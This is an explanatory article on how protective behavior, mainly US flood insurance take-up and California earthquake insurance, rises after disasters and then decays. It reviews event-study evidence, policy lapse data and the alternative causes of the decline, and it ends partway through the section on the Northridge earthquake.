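# Spikes and decay in protective behavior after disasters

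## What is the spike-and-decay pattern, and how is it measured?

Spike and decay is a pattern in how people protect themselves against rare disasters. Protection rises sharply after a flood, earthquake or similar event, then gradually falls back toward its earlier level. Researchers have looked for the pattern in household insurance, government budgets, safety law and corporate spending. Much of the best evidence comes from American flood insurance, because a single federal program has sold most of it since 1968 and has records of the policies.

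Alberto Castañeda, who runs a restaurant in Katy, near Houston, held a flood policy for ten years and never filed a claim. In 2017 he let it lapse because he wanted the cash to expand his business. Just over two months later, Hurricane Harvey flooded his house with more than two feet of water, and he spent nearly $135,000 of the restaurant's money on repairs. He then bought flood insurance again, AP reported in 2018.

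Castañeda's case shows both halves of the pattern in reverse order. More often, a household buys flood insurance after a flood, pays for it through a few dry years and then cancels. A 2023 brief from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, describes that sequence as common among people who have made no claim. Castañeda's case also shows the main difficulty of the subject, which is that an insurer's records show the cancellation but not the reason for it. He may have canceled because ten quiet years had persuaded him that a flood was unlikely, or just because he needed the money.

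### Where the observation came from

In the early 1970s, few people wanted the subsidized flood insurance that the federal government was selling. *Disaster Insurance Protection* (Kunreuther, Ginsberg and colleagues, 1978) reports that fewer than 3,000 of 21,000 flood-prone communities joined the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) in its first four years, and that fewer than 275,000 homeowners bought a policy voluntarily. When a flood did $163 million of damage in Rapid City, South Dakota, in June 1972, there were 29 policies in the whole city.

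To find out why, in 1974 the team interviewed 2,055 homeowners in 43 flood-prone areas across 13 states and 1,006 in 18 earthquake-prone areas of California. Half of the respondents had insurance. The researchers wanted to decide between two accounts of how people choose. In expected utility theory, the standard account in economics, a homeowner weighs the premium against the chance of a flood and the damage it would do. In the alternative, which they called a sequential model of choice, the homeowner must first see the hazard as a problem, then look for ways to deal with it, and only then decide whether to buy insurance, using fairly simple criteria.

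The interview results fit the sequential model better. More than 60% of the uninsured said they did not know they were eligible for cover. Past experience was the most important factor in making people see the hazard as serious. Knowing a policyholder also mattered. The probability of having insurance differed by 55 percent between people who thought the hazard was serious and knew a policyholder, and people for whom neither was true.

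This supports the rise but provides no evidence about the fall, because the interviewers spoke to each homeowner only once and could not see whether anyone later cancelled. They also could not estimate what share of households had insurance, because they had chosen a sample that was half insured.

In The Regulatory Review's *The First Modern Behavioral Economist*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalled that the availability heuristic linked psychology to the subject studied by Howard Kunreuther, the economist who led the study. People using this heuristic judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A primer from Wharton (2020) illustrates it with air travel, where people's gut estimate of the risk depends on how readily they can recall a crash. A family whose home has just flooded can easily recall a flood. After six dry years, the example comes to mind less readily,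 and the flood insurance premium starts to look like a waste.

Gallagher (2013) notes in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* that Kahneman later treated the disaster research as some of the earliest evidence for the heuristic. The heuristic remains one of several possible explanations. Economists have since compared it with models in which people learn from the record of past floods, and some of those models also produce a rise and fall in protective behavior.

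### How federal flood insurance works

Ordinary homeowners' policies in the United States exclude flood damage, so a household that wants flood cover has to buy it separately and decide each year whether to renew it. The policy lapses if the owner does not pay the next premium. According to FloodSmart, the NFIP's site for insurance agents, a new policy bought after a lapse takes 30 days to come into force, so it is risky to drop cover and wait until a storm is forecast.

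Private companies sell most of the policies, at prices the federal government sets. For most of the program's history, the price depended on the building and its flood zone, as drawn on federal maps. The most important zones here are those with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. A flood did not raise the price for the homes it hit. Prices also moved slowly. Gallagher reports that between 1996 and 2005 they rose an average of 0.61% a year after inflation for newer buildings and 1.49% for older ones. These stable prices make it easier to attribute a jump in purchases to a change in how people judge the risk. By contrast, a driver who crashes usually faces a higher premium, so what the driver then buys reflects both a new opinion of the risk and a new price.

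This is less convenient now. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025), the program began pricing each property on its own features in October 2021 and no longer uses flood zones to set premiums.

Since 1973, federal law has required flood insurance on buildings in a flood zone when the owner takes out a federally backed mortgage, as many do. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2006 study that put compliance as low as 43% in the Midwest and as high as 88% in the West. In New York City in 2016, 73% of the mortgaged properties under the rule were insured, compared with 37% of flood-zone properties without a mortgage. Gallagher, whose data end in 2007, calculates that 97% of buyers nationally bought insurance by choice, because lenders seldom enforced the requirement. Given the gap in New York, that figure seems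 high, at least for that city in 2016.

### Reading a peak and a return to baseline

Take-up is the share of eligible households or firms that hold a given protection, and it depends heavily on who counts as eligible. About 4% of all American homeowners have flood insurance, according to Insurance Business' *Only about 4% of US homeowners have flood insurance* (2026). The then head of the NFIP put take-up at half of the 10 million properties he thought needed cover, according to AP's *Flood insurance policies plunged before Harvey* (2017). Gallagher uses policies per resident. These levels are not comparable with one another, but a percentage change in any one of them is still meaningful.

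The baseline is either the level of protection before the disaster or the level expected had the disaster never happened. These can differ. The number of flood policies nationally grew from about 2 million in 1980 to 5.5 million in 2007, so a town that kept pace with the country would have ended with far more policies than it began with.

The tool for handling this is the event study. The researcher puts many floods on a common clock, relabeling each calendar year by its distance from the local flood, and takes the year just before the flood as the reference point. Take-up in every other year is then a departure from that point, measured against places that the flood did not hit. Gallagher's equation is:

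$\ln(\text{takeup}_{ct}) = \sum_{\tau} \beta_{\tau} W_{c\tau} + \alpha_c + \gamma_{st} + \varepsilon_{ct}$

$c$ is a community and $t$ a calendar year. The marker $W_{c\tau}$ equals 1 if the community is $\tau$ years past a flood (a negative $\tau$ means the flood is still to come) and 0 otherwise. $\alpha_c$ accounts for permanent features of a community, such as how much of it lies beside a river. $\gamma_{st}$ accounts for statewide events in a given year, such as a recession, and $\varepsilon_{ct}$ is what remains unexplained. The coefficients of interest are the $\beta_{\tau}$. Because the equation uses logarithms, a $\beta_1$ of 0.09 means take-up is roughly 9% higher one year after the flood than in the year before it.

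This approach assumes that, after accounting for permanent and statewide factors, chance determines which communities flood in which year. Take-up in the years before the flood provides a partial check. If it was already rising, something other than the flood was affecting it. Gallagher finds no such rise.

A hypothetical town has 10,000 homes, all eligible for flood insurance, and 1,000 of them have a policy in the year before a flood. Similar towns that don't flood provide an estimate of how many homes would have had policies without the flood.

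| Years since flood | Policies in the flooded town | Policies expected without the flood | Difference in percent | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1,080 | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1,090 | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1,071 | 1,020 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1,071 | 1,050 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 0 | 0 |

The peak is 9%, one year after the flood, and the time to baseline is eight years. By year eight the dry towns had caught up, so the flood no longer made any difference. Someone who saw only the town's own count would miss this and conclude that the town had kept nearly all its new policies.

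The 9% peak is also small in absolute terms, because it is measured relative to the 10% of homes that already had cover. Take-up rises only from 10% to 10.9%. In a town of 10,000 homes, that means 90 more are insured one year after a flood, and 8,910 still have no flood insurance.

Estimates of the effect are noisy, so researchers usually date the return to baseline from the first year in which they cannot statistically distinguish the effect from zero. The effect may not actually be zero by then, and a small or messy dataset reaches this point sooner. Policy counts also show only net changes. Gallagher's data do not separate new policies from continuing ones, so take-up could stay steady while many households let their policies lapse and others buy new ones.

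### Causes other than changed beliefs

A fall in flood insurance take-up doesn't by itself show that people have become less worried about floods, because other things, most obviously price, can cause the same decline. Texas lost more than 45,000 NFIP policies, about 7.2% of its total, in the year before June 2026, nearly nine years after Harvey. In KPRC 2's *Texas leads nation in flood insurance cancellations as costs rise* (2026), an official of the Harris County flood control district said that people grow complacent unless a flood has hit them recently. Daniel Potter, who studies Houston's population at Rice University, thought cost was the more likely cause. His own premium had more than doubled since 2017, and residents still said in surveys that they were concerned about flooding. Those surveys cover residents in general, not the people who canceled, so they make his explanation plausible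 but don't prove it. Experts disagreed in a similar way before Harvey. AP reported in 2017 that the NFIP's head blamed falling policy numbers around Houston largely on premium increases that Congress had ordered in 2012, while other experts pointed to the 16 years since the last big storm.

Insurers can also change what they offer or leave the market. Florida has been moving homeowners from Citizens, its state-backed property insurer, to private insurers. Many of them probably dropped their flood coverage after the switch, according to Claims Journal's *Without Citizens Policies, Floridians Likely Dropped Flood Coverage at the Worst Time* (2026).

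Legal requirements can produce a spike and a drop by themselves. After the 2017 hurricanes, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the NFIP, bought three-year group policies for thousands of survivors. In September 2020, it announced that the policies of about 6,690 Harvey households would all expire on October 24 (FEMA, 2020). A graph of insured households would show a rise when these policies began and a fall three years later unless the households bought standard policies, whatever they believed about floods. FEMA also makes some future disaster aid conditional on keeping flood insurance, which discourages people from dropping it.

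Flood insurance take-up can also decline because people move, even if nobody forgets the flood. Residents who lived through it might keep their policies until they sell their homes to people from out of town, who did not experience the flood and do not buy insurance. The American Economic Association's *Will there be a spike in flood insurance take-up in 2016?* (2016), a plain-language account of Gallagher's study, raises this complication. Gallagher cannot resolve it directly with his data because he does not know which policies ended when a home was sold.

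Sometimes people think the danger has shrunk because of credible new information, rather than because their memory of a disaster has faded. Insurance Journal (2014) described a homeowner near Buffalo, New York, who had dropped his insurance four months before a creek flooded his house. Revised federal maps had downgraded the risk to his property.

An event study deals with some of these causes better than others. The comparison removes the effect of a statewide price rise or a national change in the law, but not the effect of a group policy that goes only to flood victims or a wave of newcomers to the flooded town.

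### Four kinds of protection

Flood insurance may be an unusually fragile form of protection because it lapses when a household does nothing, while other forms last until someone acts to end them. This difference makes it useful to sort protections by what keeps them in place.

| What keeps it going | Example | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| A choice made anew each year | A flood insurance policy | The household does not renew |
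| A yearly budget | Preparedness staff and drills | Legislators vote less money |
| A standing rule | A building code | Legislators repeal it, or officials stop enforcing it |
| A physical structure | A levee or a raised house | It wears out, or someone removes it |

The hypothesis is that protection decays faster the more often people have to decide to renew it. If so, annual insurance should decline soonest and physical structures should last longest, with budgets and rules in between. Finding that voluntary insurance lasts as long as building codes, or that unrepealed rules lose their force as quickly as households cancel their insurance, would weaken the hypothesis.

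The early history of the NFIP gives it some weak support. After the purchase requirement of 1973, the number of residential policies rose from under 275,000 to 1,027,771 by July 1977, and Kunreuther and colleagues credited the sanctions in the new law. This is evidence that a rule can raise protection, but it is little evidence of how long the protection lasts. The categories also overlap. The mortgage rule is permanent, but it works through policies that owners must renew every year and lenders must check. In New York City, compliance rose from 61% in 2012, the year of Hurricane Sandy, to 73% in 2016, so compliance with a permanent rule may also spike after a disaster.

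A harder problem is that different kinds of protection are not randomly assigned to disasters. Governments tend to build walls and pass laws after the worst catastrophes, which people also remember longest. If a levee outlasts an insurance policy, the reason may be the levee's physical durability or the size of the flood that led people to build it. Separating these explanations requires cases in which similar disasters led to different kinds of protection, or in which one disaster led to several.

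## How much does flood insurance rise after a flood, and when does it fall back?

In the main American studies, flood insurance take-up rises by 7 to 9% after a large flood, and the rise disappears after three, five or nine years, depending on the study. Some decline would be expected because policies must be renewed every year. The timing matters because federal aid rules alone could explain a three-year rise but not a nine-year one.

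### The national estimate

Gallagher has the widest data, covering 10,841 cities, towns and villages from 1990 to 2007, in counties that hold 93% of the American population. The study includes only floods that the president declared disasters. A governor requests the declaration and lists the counties involved, and presidents have historically granted about three-quarters of flood requests. Although these are big regional floods, about 92% of the counties had at least one in those 18 years, and the median county had three.

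A disaster declaration covers whole counties, and much of a county can stay dry. To find out which communities the water reached, Gallagher used a Freedom of Information request to get the locations of more than 800,000 federal payments for clearing debris and repairing roads and public buildings. Gallagher counted a community as hit if at least one payment was for damage there. Only 32% of communities in declared counties meet this definition in the year of a flood.

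The test is still lenient, because a town can meet it with a single damaged road even if every house stayed dry. The results therefore average over towns that were under water for a week and towns that had almost no damage, and the effect on households that actually flooded is probably much larger than the average.

Gallagher then estimates the event-study equation, with its controls (known as fixed effects) for each community and for each state and year. In the year of the flood, take-up is 8% higher than in the year before it. It peaks at 9% one year later and then declines steadily, remaining statistically different from zero for nine years. Communities in the same declared counties that had no damage payments show a rise of 2 to 3%, which lasts five years. (Undamaged communities that merely share a television market with a flood respond about as strongly.)

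The result holds when Gallagher extends the data back to 1980. The earlier records don't show which communities had damage, so every community in a declared county counts as hit, but the peak is again 9%, one year after the flood. When a community floods a second time, take-up climbs and declines as it did the first time. This makes it less likely that take-up declines because towns build flood defenses after a disaster and residents drop their insurance because they are better protected. That explanation is also less likely because most of the country's large flood-control projects were complete before 1980.

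More surprisingly, expensive floods have no more effect on insurance than cheap ones. Gallagher divides the floods at the median cost, $20 in federal aid per resident of the affected counties, and finds no significant difference between the two halves in any year. But costs range from under $1 to $12,440 per resident, so the expensive half groups floods that cost $25 per resident with catastrophes. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether people remember the worst disasters for longer.

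A later reanalysis, *Structural Nested Mean Models Under Parallel Trends Assumptions* (2022), found results qualitatively similar to Gallagher's. It compares counties with similar flood histories since 1958 and estimates the effect of one flood followed by 15 years without another. The response did not differ significantly between counties that had flooded often and those that had flooded rarely.

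All of these percentages apply to a low base. As of 2019, 48% of households in flood zones and 2.2% of households elsewhere had flood insurance, according to figures cited in *Effects of Risk-based Pricing Reform on Flood Insurance Uptake* (Gourevitch, Snyder and Kousky, 2025). A 9% rise would add about four percentage points in flood zones and 0.2 points elsewhere. *Measuring flood underinsurance in the USA* (Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 70% of the yearly flood losses to single-family homes, or $17.1 billion, would be uninsured. Even at its peak, the typical rise in coverage after a flood reduces uninsured losses only slightly.

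### Why the estimates of duration differ

Two other studies find about the same peak but a faster decline. Kousky (2017), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities*, uses flood policies from all the Atlantic and Gulf coast states. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, look at places where flood insurance is voluntary.

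| Study | Events and places | Rise one year later | No longer detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher | Declared floods, nationwide, 1990–2007 | 9% | After nine years |
| Kousky | Hurricanes, Atlantic and Gulf states, 2001–2010 | 7.2% | By three years |
| Choi and colleagues | Declared flood disasters, where insurance is voluntary | 7% | After five years |

Some of the gap is probably statistical, since some datasets and models detect a small remaining effect more easily than others. In Gallagher's analysis, the effect lasts one year less when the model controls for the year alone instead of for each state and year. Ignoring floods from before the data begin lowers Gallagher's estimates by one or two percentage points, and they lose statistical significance sooner. Kousky has ten years of data, so only the earliest storms can be followed for long.

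The events also differ. Kousky counts a county as hit when the center of a hurricane passes through it, which isn't the same as a flood. Geography doesn't help explain the three-year figure, because Choi and colleagues find that the effect fades sooner in states that don't border the Atlantic or the Gulf, and all of Kousky's states are on one of those coasts.

Federal aid is a more likely explanation. After a declared disaster, FEMA may offer households grants for repairs. Recipients in high-risk areas must then buy flood insurance and keep it for at least three years, as Kousky explains in Resources' *Buying Flood Insurance after the Hurricane*. Kousky finds that take-up rises by 5% when these grants are available. Once the model accounts for the policies the aid rules required, a hurricane raises voluntary purchases by only 1.5%. On these figures, the rule accounts for roughly four-fifths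 of the 7.2% rise. Take-up can therefore fall when the requirement ends three years later, even if people still remember the storm.

The rule can't fully explain the national pattern, though. Choi and colleagues find their 7% rise in places where insurance is voluntary, and it takes five years to disappear. The rise Gallagher finds lasts nine years, far longer than the obligation, and people in undamaged towns also buy more insurance even though few of them could have received repair grants. The simplest explanation is that a compulsory rise inside flood zones, which ends abruptly after about three years, overlaps with a voluntary rise that is smaller in most places and fades more slowly. The measured duration would then depend on how much of each a study captures.

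Direct experience seems to strengthen the voluntary part of the rise in insurance. Choi and colleagues find a substantially larger response when there was also a flood the year before. Recent disasters also have more influence on people whose main home was in the disaster area than on owners of second homes.

### Who lets a policy lapse

Researchers have to follow individual policies to see whether the people who buy flood insurance after a flood are the ones who later drop it. In *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012) used identification numbers to track new policies across the program's entire portfolio from 2001 to 2009 and count how many times holders renewed them. The median new policy lasted between two and four years.

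| Years after purchase | Bought in 2001 (841,000 policies) | Bought in 2004 (986,000) | Bought in 2006 (1,299,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 78% | 73% |
| 2 | 49% | 65% | 59% |
| 3 | 39% | 55% | 48% |
| 4 | 33% | 48% | – |
| 5 | 29% | 38% | – |
| 8 | 20% | – | – |

More policies lapse at the first renewal than at any later one, and the number lapsing shrinks each year after that. A fifth of the 2001 policies were still in force eight years later. Policies from 2003 to 2006 lasted longer than those from 2001 and 2002, which Michel-Kerjan and colleagues attribute to a FEMA advertising campaign that began in 2004.

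The households in the 2006 column bought flood insurance in the year after Hurricane Katrina. The total number of policies in force grew by 14.3% that year, compared with at most 4% in the other years. But these buyers were no more likely than others to keep their policies. Fewer than half still had them after three years, a slightly smaller share than among people who had bought in 2004.

This suggests that a spike can decay through ordinary turnover. In the hypothetical town of 10,000 homes, 90 more households had insurance one year after the flood. If they all held new policies and renewed at the 2001 rates, about 44 of those policies would remain two years later, 30 after four and 18 after eight. The extra buyers would drop their insurance at the normal rate, and no similar wave of buyers would replace them in dry years.

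Some of these policies ended because the house was sold, not because the owner chose to drop coverage. A flood policy covers one owner at one address, so it ends with the sale even if the next owner buys insurance the same day. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues compare their figures with a national survey in which 15.6% of people had lived somewhere else a year earlier. The rate for homeowners is at most that high, since the survey includes renters, who move more often. Of the 2001 policies, 27% ended within a year, so moving could explain at most somewhat more than half of those endings. The typical American had also lived in the same home for five or six years, longer than the typical policy lasted.

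After earlier NFIP price increases, about a third of the policies that ended did so in connection with a home sale, according to research cited by Gourevitch and colleagues. The other two-thirds presumably belonged to households that stayed in their homes and either dropped their insurance or switched to a private insurer. Home sales also reduced coverage because new owners were less likely to buy insurance than the previous owners.

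Michel-Kerjan and colleagues find no significant difference between how long people inside and outside flood zones keep their policies, despite the higher risk and the mortgage rule in flood zones. Kousky, writing in Resources, seems to find that people in flood zones keep them longer. Among policies in force in 2012, 35 to 41% of those in flood zones were more than six years old, compared with about 23% in the lowest-risk areas.

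Both findings can be right. A snapshot of current policies overrepresents long-lasting ones, and the policy ages it shows also depend on when people bought their policies. New purchases outside flood zones more than doubled after Katrina, from 320,000 in 2005 to 664,000 in 2006, while new purchases inside them rose only from 529,000 to 635,000. An influx like that makes policies outside flood zones younger on average, even if people in both areas renew at the same rate.

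Policyholders who made a small claim in their first year, under 10% of their coverage limit, kept their insurance longer than people who made no claim, while those who claimed more than 75% of the limit dropped it sooner. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues suggest that some of those with large claims had to leave ruined houses, and that others may have thought a second flood was unlikely so soon after the first. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, and dropping a policy because of a forced move would not mean that someone had changed their mind about insurance.

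### New York after Hurricane Sandy

The main exception to the pattern comes from New York City. Hurricane Sandy struck on October 29, 2012, and flooded many houses that federal maps placed outside the flood zone. *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery* (Petkov and Ortega, 2024) divides the area around the zone into bands 250 meters wide. About 87% of houses in the flood zone flooded, as did 32% of those in the nearest band. Flooding was much less common farther out.

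Before the storm, neighborhoods mostly inside the flood zone had about 76 policies per 100 houses, and those mostly within the nearest band had 26. Policies can outnumber houses in some places, because a two-family house may have two policies. The insurance records give each policy's census tract, a small statistical area, but not its address. Petkov and Ortega therefore infer the response in each band by comparing how take-up changed across 729 tracts with different shares of their buildings in that band.

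Petkov and Ortega estimate that a tract entirely inside the flood zone had 290 extra policies in 2013, about 45% above the 2010 level. This increase had disappeared by the fourth year after Sandy. A tract entirely within the nearest band had an estimated 94 extra policies, or 85% above the earlier level, and that increase barely diminished. They describe it as lasting a decade or more, although their data end in 2021, nine years after the storm. Take-up hardly changed farther out.

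The types of policy help explain the contrast. Between 50 and 70% of the increase inside the flood zone came from the three-year group policies that FEMA arranges for disaster victims, the same kind thousands of households received after Harvey. When the group policies expired, people had to buy ordinary ones at a much higher price to stay insured, and most did not, which closely fits Kousky's account.

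Just outside the flood zone, no rule required anyone to buy flood insurance. Of the 94 extra policies there, 86 were a cheap type that cost around $400 a year and was available only to homes outside the flood zone with few past losses. Purchases were also concentrated where more houses had flooded. Petkov and Ortega conclude that these residents learned from the flood that they were at risk. Many had probably never been flooded before and had taken the map to mean that they were safe, whereas people inside the flood zone already knew about the danger.

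The explanation is plausible, but price could also explain much of the pattern. The households that kept their insurance had access to cheap policies, and the households that dropped it faced a steep increase. Petkov and Ortega acknowledge that flood-zone residents may have become more worried and still been unable to afford the premium. Voluntary take-up also had less room to grow in an area where most houses already had insurance.

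New flood maps may also have led people to buy insurance. In early 2013 FEMA released preliminary maps that would have added more than 20,000 buildings to New York's flood zone. If the maps had caused the purchases, more people should have bought insurance after the release than in the months before it. Petkov and Ortega find no such increase, though they describe the evidence as inconclusive.

A steady count also doesn't mean that the same households kept their policies. Nationally, people who bought insurance outside flood zones in the year after Katrina dropped it about as quickly as people inside the zones. Most of those buyers had probably not been flooded, so they are an imperfect comparison, but there could still have been a good deal of turnover among New York's policyholders. Petkov and Ortega also cite an earlier national study by Bradt and colleagues, which likewise found that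 the response lasted longer outside flood zones than inside them, though it faded much sooner than in New York.

The journal version, *Learning from experience* (Petkov and Ortega, 2025), keeps the central result that the increase disappeared after three years inside the flood zone but was highly persistent just outside it. This suggests that a disaster may have a lasting effect on protection when it reveals a danger people did not know they faced, provided that the protection is cheap to keep.

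### Other countries and house prices

The American spike depends on flood insurance being a separate purchase and on a government program that keeps selling it after a disaster. Other countries may have no spike. In Italy, *Climate Events and Insurance Demand* (2014) finds no significant increase in policies in the months after floods, even in areas where people gave more attention to insurance. The number of new policies was falling over the period.

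*Monitoring the evolution of individuals' flood-related adaptive behaviors over time* covers a wider range of precautions, comparing surveys of Quebec residents from 2015 and 2019. The rates of protective behavior did not change substantially, even though the province had major floods in 2017 and 2019, with weeks of media coverage. Because the surveys were four years apart, they could easily have missed a rise after the 2017 flood that had faded by 2019, but a large and lasting rise seems unlikely.

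House prices offer another way to measure concern about floods, because a buyer who fears flooding should offer less for an exposed house. Kousky notes in Resources that research has often found that prices drop after a flood. If the discount then shrinks, the cause could be repairs to damaged houses, buyers forgetting the flood, or both.

*Floods do not sink prices, historical memory does* (2025), an Italian study, separates the effect of damage from that of fear by comparing homes that flooded with homes that did not, using sales in the 15 months after a flood. Prices of damaged homes hardly moved for three months, since many of those sales had been agreed before the flood. They fell substantially between the third and ninth months, then rose again once owners had finished renovating. Homes that had not flooded showed essentially no further drop. The fall and recovery therefore look like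 the result of damage and repair, with no sign of fear that later faded. The study describes this result as surprising because much of the earlier research had found otherwise, and 15 months is too short to rule out slower changes. A temporary fall in house prices is weaker evidence of forgetting than a lapsed insurance policy, unless the researcher can show that the houses were undamaged.

### Rising prices since 2021

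Most of the estimates above predate the recent price increases. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that the average annual cost of insuring a single-family home rose by 82% between 2009 and 2023. The number of policies fell by nearly 900,000, or about 16%.

The pricing system that FEMA introduced in October 2021 accounts for some of the recent decline. New buyers pay the full risk-based price immediately, while increases for most existing policyholders are capped at 18% a year. Gourevitch and colleagues compare zip codes facing large increases with zip codes where prices were due to rise by 8% or less. By October 2024, new policies had fallen by 11 to 39% relative to the second group, and existing policies by 5 to 13%, with bigger losses where price increases were larger. Poorer areas also lost more, and where prices were due to rise most, new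 policies fell by 60% in the lowest-income quarter of zip codes and by 32% in the highest-income quarter.

Some households may have switched to private insurers, but between December 2021 and December 2023 the NFIP lost 224,000 residential policies and private companies added only 75,000.

These effects are at least as large as the typical response to a flood. They also affect the kind of household that kept its insurance after Sandy. The cheap policies that sustained take-up beside New York's flood zone are no longer widely available, and Petkov and Ortega expect premiums there to rise substantially. A family that buys insurance after a flood today pays the full price from the first year. If a family bought before the reform, its premium may rise by 18% a year as the memory of the flood fades.

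Rising premiums make the newest floods harder to interpret. For instance, the number of policies in Texas fell recently. Gallagher's estimates suggest that little of the spike after Harvey would have remained by then, but premiums were also rising, so either could have contributed to the fall. To measure the response to the floods of 2025 and 2026, researchers will need to compare flooded communities with unflooded ones where premiums rose by a similar amount.

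## What happened to earthquake insurance and strengthening of buildings in California after its earthquakes?

Earthquake insurance in California spread for twenty years, through a series of damaging earthquakes, and then the number of policies fell by almost half between 1996 and 2000. The steepest drop came just as insurers began charging more for policies that covered less, so it is poor evidence that people had forgotten the danger, even though the overall pattern resembles a larger version of the rise and fall in flood insurance.

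An ordinary homeowners' policy in California covers fires started by an earthquake, but not damage from the shaking. Households have to buy cover for shaking separately, and mortgage lenders generally don't require it. In the mid-1990s Freddie Mac, one of the two large buyers of American mortgages, tried to require earthquake insurance for some condominiums. The state legislature passed an urgent law to slow this down, and Freddie Mac eventually withdrew the requirement, according to Marshall's *The California Earthquake Authority* (2017). Take-up in California is therefore a better measure of voluntary decisions than take-up in a flood zone, provided that insurers are willing to sell.

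### Take-up before and after Loma Prieta

About 5% of California homeowners had earthquake insurance in 1973–74, although the San Fernando earthquake had damaged homes and public buildings around Los Angeles less than three years earlier. The geographer Risa Palm used that figure as the baseline for three later surveys of homeowners.

The timing of the first was lucky. Between May and July 1989, as Palm and Hodgson (1992), in *Earthquake Insurance*, describe, the researchers mailed a 13-page questionnaire to homeowners in four counties and got 1,786 replies. Contra Costa and Santa Clara are in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Los Angeles and San Bernardino are in southern California. That October the Loma Prieta earthquake struck the Bay Area, killing 62 people and damaging 18,300 houses. Palm surveyed the four counties again in 1990 and 1993, with the results that Palm (1998), in *Demand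 for Disaster Insurance*, reports:

| County | Insured in 1989 | Insured in 1990 | Change in percentage points, 1989–90 | Insured in 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara (Bay Area) | 40.4% | 50.9% | +10.5 | 54.0% |
| Contra Costa (Bay Area) | 22.4% | 29.3% | +6.9 | 36.6% |
| Los Angeles (south) | 39.6% | 45.8% | +6.2 | 51.6% |
| San Bernardino (south) | 29.2% | 34.6% | +5.4 | 42.6% |

Earthquake insurance coverage rose by 10.5 percentage points in a year in Santa Clara, the county that Loma Prieta shook hardest of the four. But it also rose by five or six points in the two southern counties, hundreds of miles from the damage. If coverage would have risen by roughly that much in the Bay Area anyway, the earthquake added between four and five points in Santa Clara and about one in Contra Costa. Relative to its starting level, coverage rose by 26% and 31% in the Bay Area counties and by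 16% and 18% in the southern ones. The gap of around ten percentage points is close to the 9% peak after a flood, though this may be a coincidence. Each 1989 figure has a margin of error of about four or five points, and some people in the south probably bought policies because of news of the earthquake.

Take-up rose in all four counties over the next three years, most of all in San Bernardino, where the strong Landers and Big Bear earthquakes struck in 1992. People may have been responding to newer earthquakes, so the surveys can't show how long the effect of Loma Prieta would have lasted alone.

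Most of the increase since the 1970s also came before Loma Prieta. Two moderate earthquakes, at Coalinga in 1983 and Whittier Narrows in 1987, are one likely reason. Another is a state law that, from 1985, required companies selling homeowners' insurance to also offer earthquake cover, and to repeat the offer every two years. In interviews in the 1970s, Kunreuther had found that many uninsured people did not know they could buy disaster insurance. Regular offers would inform such people. Seismologists were also forecasting a catastrophic earthquake by the end of the century. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes.

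The survey rates look too high, at least for Los Angeles. Insurers' records for the end of 1994 show earthquake cover on 36.4% of homeowners' policies there, compared with 51.6% in the 1993 survey. The gap is about eight points in Santa Clara and only two in Contra Costa. People who worry about earthquakes may be more willing to complete a 13-page questionnaire about them. Still, the long rise was real, since the same records show a statewide rate of 30.6%.

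### What the experience of damage changed

Palm's team surveyed Bay Area homeowners just before the earthquake and again afterward. According to the publisher's summary of Palm (1992), *After a California Earthquake*, the homeowners thought the risk was higher after the earthquake, but most were fatalistic and still took no steps to protect themselves. Those whose homes were damaged were more likely to buy insurance. Direct damage seems to have had a similar effect around New York after Hurricane Sandy.

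Homeowners' beliefs about their own risk also predicted who had insurance better than anything else the surveys measured. In Santa Clara in 1989, 57% of insured homeowners thought a major earthquake was at least somewhat likely to damage their home seriously, compared with 27% of the uninsured. Income, age, home equity and distance from a fault made no consistent difference. This doesn't prove that belief leads people to buy insurance, because paying several hundred dollars a year for it gives them a reason to believe they need it.

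An earthquake may sometimes affect insurance take-up for much longer. In 1989, between 60 and 80% of respondents in the San Fernando Valley, where the 1971 earthquake struck, had insurance, compared with 30 to 40% in southeastern Los Angeles County. Palm and Hodgson suggest that experience of the 1971 earthquake may explain the difference, which would mean its effect had lasted 18 years. However, statewide take-up was still only about 5% two or three years after that earthquake, so any such effect must have been either very local or slow to appear. Perhaps people who had lived through it were more likely to accept a policy once insurers had to offer them one.

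Loma Prieta also led to a new state insurance fund, which lasted one year. Earthquake policies at the time had a 10% deductible, so the owner of a house insured for $150,000 paid for the first $15,000 of repairs. After public complaints, the legislature set up the fund to cover the deductible from January 1992, paid for by a surcharge of $12 to $60 on homeowners' policies. Marshall, who was the fund's lawyer, describes it as compulsory, but Roth (1998), in *Earthquake Insurance Protection in California*, describes it as a popular product that about 90% of homeowners bought. Many homeowners seem to have been unsure too, since a common reason for paying in Palm's 1993 survey was a belief that they had to.

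The fund was far too small. Roth calculates that the Northridge earthquake, two years later, would have cost it $1.2 billion when it had about $400 million. The legislature repealed the fund at the request of the insurance commissioner, who feared the political consequences if it could not pay. The repeal came in a year with 16 damaging earthquakes, so fading memory can hardly have been the cause.

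### Why take-up fell after Northridge

The Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles on January 17, 1994. About 40% of homes in the Northridge area had earthquake insurance. The first industry estimate of insured losses was $2.5 billion, but by July 1995 the estimate had risen to $12.5 billion, more than all the earthquake premiums insurers had collected in California that century.

Many homeowners across California wanted earthquake insurance after hearing that insurers were paying out $30,000 to $50,000 on average around Northridge. Insurers wanted to sell less of it, but the law required them to offer it to anyone who bought homeowners' insurance. Their only legal option was to sell fewer homeowners' policies, which mortgage borrowers must have, and companies with some 94% of the market restricted or refused sales. Roth reports that the insured share around Northridge did not change during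 1994 because insurers were trying not to add policies. Policy counts therefore could not have shown a spike in demand, if the earthquake caused one.

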